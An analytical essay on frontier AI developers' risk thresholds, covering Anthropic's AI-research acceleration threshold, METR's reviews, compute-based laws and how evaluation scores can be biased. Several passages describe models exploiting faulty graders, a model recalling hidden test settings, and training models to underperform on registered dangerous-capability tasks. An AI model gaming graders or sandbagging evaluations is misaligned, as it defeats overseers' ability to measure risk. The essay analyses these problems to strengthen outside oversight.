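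On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the lower level. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed it, the company would have had to write an affirmative case describing the most pressing risks from a model that pursues goals its developers did not intend, and how it had reduced those risks. Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which uses a single definition instead of a lower and a higher level. To meet it, AI would have to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

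The timing looks bad on its own, because Anthropic dropped the threshold two weeks after it was struggling to show that its best model was below it. But Anthropic had also published a sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. That report covers much of what an affirmative case would have covered, which makes it less likely that Anthropic dropped the threshold to escape the work that came with it. Dropping it did let Anthropic avoid having to say that a model had crossed.

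In April 2026 Anthropic revised the definition again, after readers pointed out that "doubling the rate of progress" could mean either that AI models as a whole improve twice as fast or that each researcher gets twice as much done. Anthropic chose the first meaning and wrote that the edit did not significantly change the policy's substance.

The two readings give very different answers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes informal polls from October 2026 in which Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that the company's best internal model had sped up their own work about twelvefold. METR, which studied the company's research for 11 weeks that autumn, estimated that the models themselves were improving about twice as fast as before. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but even if the staff overstated the effect fivefold, their productivity had more than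 doubled. Researchers can try many more ideas and still have to wait for the same training runs, so the threshold is much harder to meet under the reading Anthropic chose. That reading is arguably also the better one, because the danger lies in how quickly the models improve.

By November 2026 the policy set out two ways to meet the threshold, as Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other concerns the pace of improvement, and has several parts:

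- Anthropic must "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as it would see in two years at baseline.
- It compares the pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
- AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

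This text is more careful than the February one, but it also requires judgement in more places. Someone at Anthropic has to estimate how fast the company would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe.

### "Less than two" or "roughly two"

Anthropic applies the threshold in its risk reports, which describe the dangers from its models every few months. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February 2026 report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists an updated threshold for automated research among the policy changes since the previous report. Readers comparing the two reports therefore had to allow for changes in both the threshold and the models.

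In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less definite in the private version, which METR read. According to Brinsa, the private report's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic also wrote that it "seems plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

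"Less than two" and "roughly two" both accurately describe 1.97, but METR thought the second would have been more informative. This seems right, since no available method can measure the pace of AI research to within 2%. Readers would have concluded from the public version that Anthropic was below the threshold, but from the private one that nobody could tell.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, covers the models that Anthropic had on July 15. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed". These positions are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low, so a company can declare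 one without admitting that its models are dangerous.

### One estimate, several answers

On the same day, METR published a separate estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing by October. The estimate covers a later period and includes newer models, so it cannot settle whether the July models had crossed the threshold. But it shows how much the answer depends on the rule for judging a crossing.

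The measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If half the probability lies above 1.9 and only 2.5% lies above 2.8, the chance that the true figure is at least two is roughly 40%.

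| Rule for declaring the threshold crossed | Figure that decides it | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|
| The best estimate is at least 2 | 1.9 | No |
| Nobody can rule out 2 | Upper end of the interval, 2.8 | Yes |
| The company is nearly certain of 2 | Lower end of the interval, 1.5 | No |
| The company expects to reach 2 | A forecast | Depends on the forecast |

A developer that registered only "a doubling of the pace of progress" could defend any of these rules after seeing the data, so the registered plan would need to name the rule as well as the number.

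The interval also leaves out a good deal of uncertainty because, as Brinsa notes, it covers only the error in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how difficulty varies across tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate dropped to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are.

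The choice of baseline matters for a similar reason. Anthropic had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which may make the later increase look larger than it is. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company's score now rises by 20 points a year. Its pace has doubled if the baseline is a slow period of 10 points a year, but has risen by only about half if the baseline is a faster period of 13. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring a comparison with the fastest extended progress the company has seen without AI's help, which makes the threshold harder to cross.

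Then there is the share of the speed-up that AI caused. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, and considered that figure substantially uncertain. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI's share of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have brought the pace to about 1.7. Under a rule that AI must double the pace by itself, the observed pace would have to reach

$$1 + \frac{1}{0.8} = 2.25.$$

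Under Anthropic's policy, AI need only plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, so the threshold stays at a factor of two. Someone could delay the trigger by changing only that clause.

METR's overall judgement rested on more than the index. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic had redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative. Most of the team concluded that models were probably improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. People who read the same material disagreed about the threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the assessment alongside the policy and thought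 the threshold "has already been crossed".

### Crossed by expectation

Anthropic declared the threshold met five days after METR's assessment, in a securities filing. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company that does this has to describe its risks to investors. Zinner traces one passage through three versions:

- On October 26 Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
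- On November 2 it added that it had already failed to do so in the past. It also said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On November 10 it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, and not on what it had observed from current models.

The last version also dropped a sentence saying that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. A day earlier, in its report on the new model Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had written that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that the report and the declaration can both be true, because the report is about a single model and the declaration is about where the company's research is heading. But a customer who read only the report would have got a different impression from an investor who read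 the filing. Two days after the declaration, Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

A good argument for letting expectations count is that by the time benchmark scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind the tested models is over, and the developer may already be using its results to build the next ones. A company that waited for proof would always act late. Anthropic's admission that it missed a past acceleration supports this.

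Expectations also leave the developer with the most discretion, because it makes the forecasts and holds nearly all the data. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Without a date, a company whose pace has risen from 1.2 to 1.5 could say either that it expects to reach two eventually or that it does not expect to reach two with its next model. A registered forecast would be easier to check. For example, the developer could record in January a 30% chance of a doubled pace by December, under a rule that the threshold is crossed when that chance exceeds, say, 25%. Outsiders could then score a series of such forecasts against what happened.

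Anthropic used its discretion here to declare the threshold crossed when it could have kept quiet. This counts against the simplest account of gaming, in which a developer always picks the interpretation that lets it continue as before. Securities law may also have mattered, because it punishes companies for misleading investors about important risks, but nobody outside Anthropic can say how much it affected the timing.

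### The price of declaring

Anthropic's (2026) announcement of version 3.0 explained why the company was moving away from fixed thresholds with fixed consequences. Capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models could now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had arrived before such studies could finish.

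The other main reason was that Anthropic doubted it could meet the safeguards required at higher thresholds on its own. It cited a RAND report that called the strictest level of security for AI models "currently not possible". The company considered defining those safeguards so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Instead, it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Many of its plans became public goals that it grades itself on.

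This leads to a general problem with thresholds. Let $p$ be the developer's own estimate of the probability that its model has crossed the line, $C$ the cost of declaring a crossing, and $L$ the loss the developer expects if the model has crossed and it said nothing. A developer that cares only about these costs declares a crossing when

$$pL > C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

Suppose, hypothetically, that $L$ is $100 million. If declaring requires $30 million of extra safeguards, the developer will declare once it is more than 30% sure that the threshold has been crossed. If it instead requires a long pause that costs $90 million, the developer will wait until it is 90% sure. At the 40% probability from METR's October interval, it would declare if it faced the safeguards but not if it faced the pause. Tougher consequences therefore make the developer demand more evidence before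 it declares.

Anthropic's record fits this reasonably well. In May 2025 it switched on its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, which mainly address chemical and biological weapons. It says it applied the safeguards as a precaution when it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, and that these particular safeguards came at reasonable cost. In November 2026 it declared the AI research threshold met on the basis of forecasts, under a policy that no longer tied the threshold to commitments it doubted it could keep. Other explanations are possible, since its models had also become much more capable in the meantime.

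Lowering $C$ has a drawback. If crossing a threshold places almost no burden on a developer, the developer will declare it honestly, but little will change. After the November declaration, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications". Its plans for this stage include keeping records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour. These measures could be valuable, but they do not amount to a pause.

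A developer can also revise the safeguards without changing the threshold. On May 14, 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended a footnote to the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated, state-compromised insiders from its scope, and the new footnote excluded sophisticated insiders in general as well. Anthropic described the revision as minor, and it may well have been, but it made the standard easier to meet just as the standard was about to apply. Anyone who tracked only the thresholds would have missed it.

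### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep the same powers in-house. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on each model and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or an appointee then decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Proposed changes to the framework go through the same group and decision-makers. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announced the adjustment publicly and kept its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

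The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on "early warning" tests with alert thresholds set below the dangerous level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company draws up a response plan and its own governance bodies review it. Google writes the framework and has revised it since. Neither company gives an outsider a vote on whether a model has crossed a threshold, or a veto over changes to its framework.

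The three companies also word their AI research thresholds differently enough that they could reach different answers from the same evidence. Google DeepMind's 2025 text gave a doubling of the 2020 to 2024 pace as an example of substantial acceleration, which is close to Anthropic's definition. OpenAI's "Critical" level required either a superhuman AI researcher or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company progressing at 1.9 times its old pace would be close to Google DeepMind's example but far from OpenAI's "Critical" level. OpenAI defined its lower "High" level by comparing the model to a capable mid-career research engineer assisting every researcher. That is the kind of productivity measure Anthropic ruled out for its own threshold.

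### Drawing the line in computing power

A legislature that wants less room for interpretation can use a quantity that engineers already count. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. For a standard language model, a common approximation is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 30 trillion tokens needs about $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations, just under the line. With 34 trillion tokens it would be just over. The law also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay under the line by splitting one training run into stages.

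Developers don't choose the wording or the measure of a trigger like this. But it is a weak indicator of danger, and it gets weaker every year as training methods improve. The same figure of $10^{26}$ appeared in a US executive order in October 2023, when no public model was known to have reached it. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that, as of December 2026, most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year fell below it, including some that advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms.

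If Kaplan counts operations as the law does, those models are not frontier models under SB 53, and the law's duty to publish a report with each new frontier model does not apply to them. Anthropic has published such reports anyway. Staying under the threshold need not have been deliberate, since any company would like to get the same ability from less computing power. Kaplan also says that public estimates of the models' training compute have typically been too high, so outsiders who relied on them would have thought the law applied when it may not have. Even with a purely numerical threshold, often only the developer knows whether a model has crossed it.

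SB 53 lets companies set their own thresholds. It requires large developers to publish a framework, including how they define and assess dangerous capabilities, and lets the state fine them if they do not follow it. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which makes quiet revisions harder. But the risk of fines also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to recommend a looser threshold, because a vague promise is harder to break than a strict one.

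OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures a model's error in predicting text after the first and largest stage of training. Laboratories would agree not to go below a given loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss falls with better algorithms as well as with more computing power, so this limit would not become outdated as the $10^{26}$ threshold has. Kaplan welcomes the idea but thinks the measure has drawbacks that a full regime would have to compensate for. One weakness is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer that reached the limit could still build a more capable model, with the same loss, by putting its effort into that stage.

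The European Union's AI Act combines a compute threshold with judgement. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses a systemic risk, but lets the developer argue otherwise. It also allows the European Commission to designate models below the threshold on other grounds. An unusually capable model trained with less compute can therefore still come under the rules, but only if the Commission notices it.

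### Who else could hold these powers

Outsiders could write the capability thresholds. This would stop a developer from choosing wording that its next model is sure to satisfy, and would make companies comparable. The compute line is the closest thing to a trial of this so far, and it suggests that outsiders find it easier to set a threshold than to keep it up to date. Outsiders would also need a developer's internal data to define a threshold such as a doubled pace of research, because each company has a different baseline. It might work for a regulator to set the wording and the rule for judging a crossing, such as "a 25% chance that the pace has doubled", and for the developer to propose a measure that the regulator must approve.

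An early-warning margin sets the trigger below the level that would be dangerous. In the hacking example, the developer could be required to act at seven successes instead of ten. A model with a true success rate of 60%, reduced to 45% by the poor harness, would then trigger the safeguards 87% of the time, up from 41%. But there would also be more false alarms. A model with a true success rate of 40% would trigger the safeguards 75% of the time, up from 24%. A wide margin makes sense only if the first response is easy to carry out, such as a larger test or an outside review, and the more burdensome safeguards are reserved for the higher threshold.

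The upper end of METR's interval for the pace of research is about 1.5 times the best estimate, which gives an idea of the margin needed. To be confident of catching a true doubling, a company would need to act when its best estimate reached about 1.4. Anthropic would indisputably have passed that point by July, when the indicator METR examined stood at 1.97.

Developers have found margins hard to establish. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for tests with a sixfold "scaling buffer", to give warning well before larger models became dangerous. In October 2024 the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer. It could not predict that far ahead with any confidence using its techniques, and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. A margin stated in test scores is less ambitious than one stated in future scale, but easier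 for an outsider to verify.

Having an outsider judge crossings would most directly address the problem of cost, because the outsider does not pay for the safeguards. METR's review is encouraging on this point because its staff found and reported a gap between the public and private accounts of the same evidence. But they had no power to declare a threshold crossed, and they published their view of the July 15 models 113 days after that date, when Anthropic had newer models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, the authority to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. That strengthens the reviews, but the company still decides whether a threshold has been crossed.

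A regulator could avoid the delay by treating the threshold as crossed whenever the developer or the assessor thinks a crossing is plausible, until they settle the matter. METR's finding on the July models would have met that standard. It would not have met a standard that required the assessor to think a crossing more likely than not, because most of the researchers involved leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed the threshold. The choice of standard matters at least as much as who applies it.

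It is harder to take control of revisions away from developers, because the thresholds do need revising. One compromise is to apply a new version only to models whose training starts after it is published. Stricter revisions could still take effect at once. Under this rule, Anthropic's 2025 levels would have stayed in force for Opus 4.6 and for any model already in training when version 3.0 appeared. The company would have had to keep stating whether those models could automate entry-level research, however subjective the answer.

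The protection would not last long when companies release several models a year. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between February 24 and May 26, 2026. People would also disagree about which revisions were stricter. Anthropic said it changed its chemical and biological threshold that May to "better track the threat model of concern", which could make some models more likely to cross it and others less likely. Developers could avoid that argument by reporting each model against both the old and the new text for a year after any change, so that readers could see whether the revision changed the result for that model. A threshold for the pace of research applies to a company rather than a single model, so its old text would have to stay in use until a fixed date.

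## Training toward the registered tasks

Registering or publishing a task makes it a possible training target. Once the developer has registered its 20 hacking tasks, its engineers know exactly what the model will face, and they may still have weeks or months to train it for those tasks. A plan that fixes the tasks, budget, scoring and trigger does not prevent this.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen put software in some of its cars that recognised the official US test from steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. The emission controls worked properly during the test and less well on the road. The inputs matched the federal test procedure closely, and Bucknall and colleagues suspect that Volkswagen needed detailed knowledge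 of the procedure to write such precise software. An AI developer would probably not need software that recognises the test, because it usually knows when outsiders are testing its model and keeps control of the model throughout.

Training that touches the registered tasks is often innocent, though, and it can push a score in either direction:

- Tasks or answers can get into the training data by accident, usually from public websites. This contamination raises the score, which in a dangerous-capability test works against the developer. It also gives the developer a reason to throw out a high score.
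- Developers train models on similar tasks all the time, because customers want models that can find and fix software bugs. This usually raises the score too, and the gain in skill may be real.
- Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, which raises scores on safety tests. The training has worked if the model also refuses harmful requests it has never seen. If the model has learned only the registered wording, the score is misleading.
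- A developer could train a model to do badly on the registered dangerous tasks while the wider ability remains. The model would then escape the safeguards without being any safer.

Honest safety work also lowers a capability score. A model should get a low score if its developer has removed its hacking skill, and an assessor needs a way to distinguish that model from one that has only become worse at 20 particular tasks.

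### The gap between registered and held-out tasks

The basic measure is the difference between the model's success rate on held-out tasks and its success rate on the registered ones. Suppose that, after months of training, the model solves 6 of the 20 registered tasks, well short of the ten that would trigger safeguards. The assessor then runs it on 200 held-out tasks, and it solves 110. The gap is 55% minus 30%, or 25 points. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance, is

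$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{20} + \frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{200}} \approx 0.108.$$

The gap is therefore about 2.3 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, only about 2% of the time. In a safety test, the warning sign is the reverse, such as a model that refuses 98% of the registered harmful requests but only 70% of new ones.

A 25-point gap between a model's scores on the registered and held-out tasks doesn't show what caused it. One set may be easier than the other. An assessor can reduce that risk by writing 220 tasks and drawing the 20 registered ones at random. It can also run several older models that nobody trained on the registered tasks. If those models average a ten-point gap in the same direction, difficulty probably explains ten of the 25 points. Even the remaining 15 would not prove intent, because engineers can copy a task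 into the training data by mistake.

The measure is also rather insensitive when the registered set is small. The developer in the example needs a gap of only 15 points to avoid the safeguards, and that is 1.3 standard errors with 20 registered tasks. An assessor that flagged only gaps of at least two standard errors would miss it about three times in four. Writing more held-out tasks would hardly help, since most of the uncertainty comes from the 20 registered tasks. With 200 registered tasks, the same gap would be about three standard errors.

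A regulator could avoid this problem by applying the threshold to the held-out score and treating the registered tasks as public examples. The assessor could then use the gap between the two scores to learn something about how the developer had trained the model, but the decision on safeguards would not depend on detecting that gap.

Held-out tasks can also miss the effects of this training. If it makes the model worse at every task that involves finding a hidden piece of text, scores on the registered and held-out tasks both fall and the gap between them disappears, although the model may still be able to break into a real network. To check whether it can, an assessor has to change the test format or train the model further and see whether the skill returns.

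### Giving every model the same preparation

Ordinary benchmarks provide good evidence of what such further training can reveal. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied training that prepares a model for a *type* of test without using the actual questions, a practice they regard as legitimate, or at least unavoidable. For example, some developers mix question-and-answer exercises into the first stage of training.

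The team tested 56 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. They split the models into those trained before and after November 2023, when developers' reports began to mention such practices, and fitted the equation

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon.$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is pretraining compute, $c_e$ is the point at which models start to beat guessing, $r$ is the score from guessing, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the accuracy advantage of newer models at equal compute, which was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

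They then fine-tuned every model (gave it a short round of extra training) on the same practice material. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. Both advantages shrank to half a point. The team also deliberately created an advantage by fine-tuning some of the older models, then removed it by fine-tuning every model on the same material.

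| Comparison | Test | Advantage before equal preparation (points) | After (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer models over older ones | GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with extra training over older models without | MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older models with extra training over older models without | GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |

Memorised questions probably do not explain the advantage. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear lead in the usual format, which takes the option the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. When the team rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Their skill at multiple-choice tests had improved more than their knowledge.

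This matters for dangerous capabilities because a model that is unfamiliar with a test can seem to know nothing. On MMLU, the older models did no better than guessing until their training reached about $10^{22}$ operations. After practice on 64,000 examples, that threshold fell to about $6 \times 10^{20}$. A tester who skipped the practice could have concluded that a model lacked knowledge it would have shown after practice.

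Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving every model the same preparation before comparing scores. They think nobody can effectively detect or forbid training on the test task, and they compare it to altitude training, which Olympic organisers allowed for everyone after the 1968 Games in Mexico City. The recommendation suits a capability test, since practice tends to raise scores. Shared preparation might also restore a skill that a developer had suppressed only superficially, but the team tested it on models that had gained from extra training, not on models trained to fail.

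The correction, which is to fine-tune every model on similar tasks before testing it, has drawbacks in this setting. An assessor needs permission to fine-tune the model and a training set of dangerous tasks, which is itself hazardous. Equal preparation makes models comparable with one another, but a threshold such as "half of the tasks" is an absolute level, so someone would have to set it for models that have had the preparation. Practice may also teach a skill that the model lacked. Whether that counts as a false alarm depends on the threat, because a thief who stole the model could give it the same practice, while an ordinary customer might not be able to.

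### Contaminated and worn-out benchmarks

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported evidence of contamination in a benchmark that OpenAI had created 18 months earlier, and advised developers to stop using it. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from public software projects, and AI developers often train on the code of those projects. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for at least some tasks. Google's model, Gemini 3 Flash, reproduced both for one task when given only its identification number.

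These probes show that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how much this affected their scores. OpenAI did find that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible because their hidden checks required details missing from the instructions. In its written reasoning for one of these tasks, the model recalled from the software's release history the exact setting that the checks required.

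OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because it had found less contamination there and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Much of that increase may be real progress, since coding models improved quickly over the period. But OpenAI also estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and it withdrew its recommendation.

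Developers want high scores on these benchmarks, so the cases are weak evidence about whether anyone would train a model to score low. They are relevant, though, to whether a developer could use contamination as an excuse to discount successes. A developer whose model solves 12 hacking tasks could say it had memorised three and report nine. Before removing a success, an assessor should ask for specific evidence of memorisation, such as a solution that the model recites word for word or writes straight out where a skilled person would need to experiment. OpenAI recommends checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before it starts work. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every public ranking should come with leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset. In a capability test, the plan should fix the rule for choosing that subset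 in advance. Otherwise, the developer could choose the subset that gives the lowest score.

Hidden tasks may not stay useful for long. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found that nearly half had saturated, meaning they no longer distinguished well between the models. Benchmarks curated by experts resisted saturation better, but keeping the test data private made no clear difference. Models can saturate a test without gaming it, simply by improving, so an assessor gains little by hiding easy tasks.

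### When to announce what a test contains

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares telling people what a test will cover to announcing where traffic police are. If drivers know where the police are, they slow down there and speed elsewhere. If they don't know, they face a small risk of a fine on every road. In an earlier version, *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004), Lazear concludes that secrecy is better when there are many police or when the fine is high compared with the benefit of speeding, because drivers then obey the law everywhere. Otherwise, they ignore a secret patrol, and announcing its location at least slows them down there. Lazear argues that, by the same logic, pupils who find learning hard do better if they know exactly what is on the exam, while the exam for more advanced pupils can be less predictable.

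The hacking test can be put in the same terms. Suppose there are $N$ kinds of attack that a model might help with, and the assessor can afford to test $m$ of them. Making the model safe against one kind costs the developer $c$, and failing a test on it costs $F$. If the assessor announces the list, the developer does the work on those $m$ kinds as long as $F > c$. If the assessor keeps the list secret, the developer does the work on all $N$ kinds when

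$$\frac{m}{N}F > c,$$

and otherwise on none. With 20 tests for 200 kinds of attack and a loss of $5 million per failure, secrecy works as long as the safety work costs less than $500,000 per kind. If it costs $200,000, the developer protects against all 200 kinds under secrecy and only 20 under an announced list. If it costs $1 million, the developer does nothing under secrecy, and the announced list is better.

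Keeping the tasks secret probably works better for frontier developers, because a delayed release can cost them a great deal and an assessor with a large budget can run many tests. A small company with little to lose may do more safety work if it gets a clear list of tasks. A regulator can also make secrecy effective by raising the penalty, but this increases the reward for every other way of biasing the score.

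Choosing at random which model to test helps in some cases where there are too few secret tests to matter. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that occasional periods of unusually heavy policing can be part of the best strategy. Suppose the assessor has 60 secret tests for three models, and the safety work costs $1 million per kind of attack. Running 20 tests on each model would achieve nothing. If the assessor instead picked one model at random, told its developer early and ran all 60 tests on it, the expected loss would rise to $1.5 million per kind, and the developer would protect that model against all 200 kinds. The other two models would get no tests, a trade that traffic police can accept but a regulator worried about a single catastrophic release probably can't.

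Lazear's exam is meant to make pupils learn, but an AI evaluation also has to measure safety. Even where announcing the list produces the most safety work, the score covers only the 20 kinds of attack that the developer knew would be tested. The assessor would still need held-out tasks to learn about the other 180.

### Adjusting the training after each result

A developer can also lower its score without training on any registered task, by repeatedly changing the training and checking the results on those tasks. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that offers AI agents tempting shortcuts, distinguishes this from data contamination. In the first case, information about the test reaches the model through the evaluator, when somebody keeps querying the same test set.

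Suppose the developer makes a small change to the training that has no effect on hacking skill, runs the 20 tasks, and keeps the change if the model solves nine or fewer. Each try then has the usual 13% chance of clearing the model by luck. After five tries the chance that at least one has worked is

$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^5 \approx 0.5,$$

and after ten it is about three in four. In practice it would be lower, because a slightly altered model tends to succeed and fail on the same tasks as before. The developer could sincerely believe that the change it kept had made the model safer.

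Testing on new tasks reveals this kind of luck. The chosen model would still solve about 60% of 200 new tasks, and its score would trigger the safeguards more than 99% of the time. New tasks are less effective against adjustments that actually change how the model behaves on anything resembling the test.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) is mainly about those. Apollo, which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, worries about AI systems that covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend, but its account applies more widely. Developers respond to many problems during training. If a model starts exploiting a faulty grader, for example, the engineers can repair the grader and restart from before the problem, or they can add training data meant to overwrite the bad behaviour. Each response may be reasonable, but Apollo argues that together they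 form an optimisation process, which can make the warning signs look better without fixing the underlying problem. A developer that repeatedly sees alarming reasoning in a model's private notes and responds by training on nicer-looking notes is doing almost the same thing as training the notes directly.

Apollo's remedy is a process review, in which the developer logs each intervention, what prompted it and what it did, and shares the log with an outside reviewer. For the hacking test, an entry might record that the model solved 12 tasks on Monday, engineers removed some security-related material on Tuesday, and the model solved nine on Friday. The reviewer could then ask whether the removal was part of a general effort to make the model safer or was just meant to lower the score.

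Apollo Research considers process reviews easier to arrange than inspections of training data, because the developer can black out sensitive details, but it says nobody yet knows how much of this pressure is acceptable. Apollo hopes to carry out training assessments itself, so it has a stake in the idea. For registered tests, a reviewer could start by checking how often the developer ran the registered tasks during training and how many changes followed. The developer writes the log of these runs and changes, so a dishonest one could leave entries out. A reviewer might catch some omissions by comparing the log with records of computer use, but a process review is much better at exposing unintentional drift than deliberate concealment.

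### Sealed tasks, rotation and fingerprints

Registering a description of the tasks, instead of the tasks themselves, removes much of the temptation to train toward them. The plan could specify 200 network-hacking tasks, a third of them easy, a third medium and a third hard, and include a few worked examples. The assessor writes the actual tasks and keeps them secret until the test. The developer can still train on the examples or similar ones, but to lower the model's score on 200 unseen tasks, it would have to weaken the model at network hacking in general, which is much closer to removing the skill.

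Using a sealed task can expose it to the developer, because outside testers usually reach a commercial model through the developer's servers, where the developer can record every question. Some companies offer not to keep the data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that testers could verify this. They cite ARC-AGI, a reasoning-puzzle benchmark whose creators tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set and held back the fully private one for fear of leaks.

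The safest policy is to use each sealed task on only one model from each developer and then retire it. That is expensive when a developer releases several models a year, and what happened to SWE-Bench Pro suggests that good tasks are hard to write quickly. An assessor could save money by replacing 50 of its 200 tasks each time and comparing the model's scores on the new and old tasks. The standard error of that comparison is about eight points, so it would reliably detect only large gaps.

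Secrecy creates a problem in the other direction, because an assessor could swap tasks after seeing the results. A hashed commitment prevents this with the kind of cryptographic fingerprint that academic researchers have used to freeze a plan. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, which any edit to the file would change, and nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the file. Before the test, the assessor publishes

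$$h = H(T \parallel r),$$

where $T$ is the file of tasks and $r$ is a long random string added to it. After the test it releases both, and anyone can recompute $h$ and confirm that the tasks are the ones it had fixed beforehand. The random string stops the developer from guessing the contents and checking its guesses against the fingerprint.

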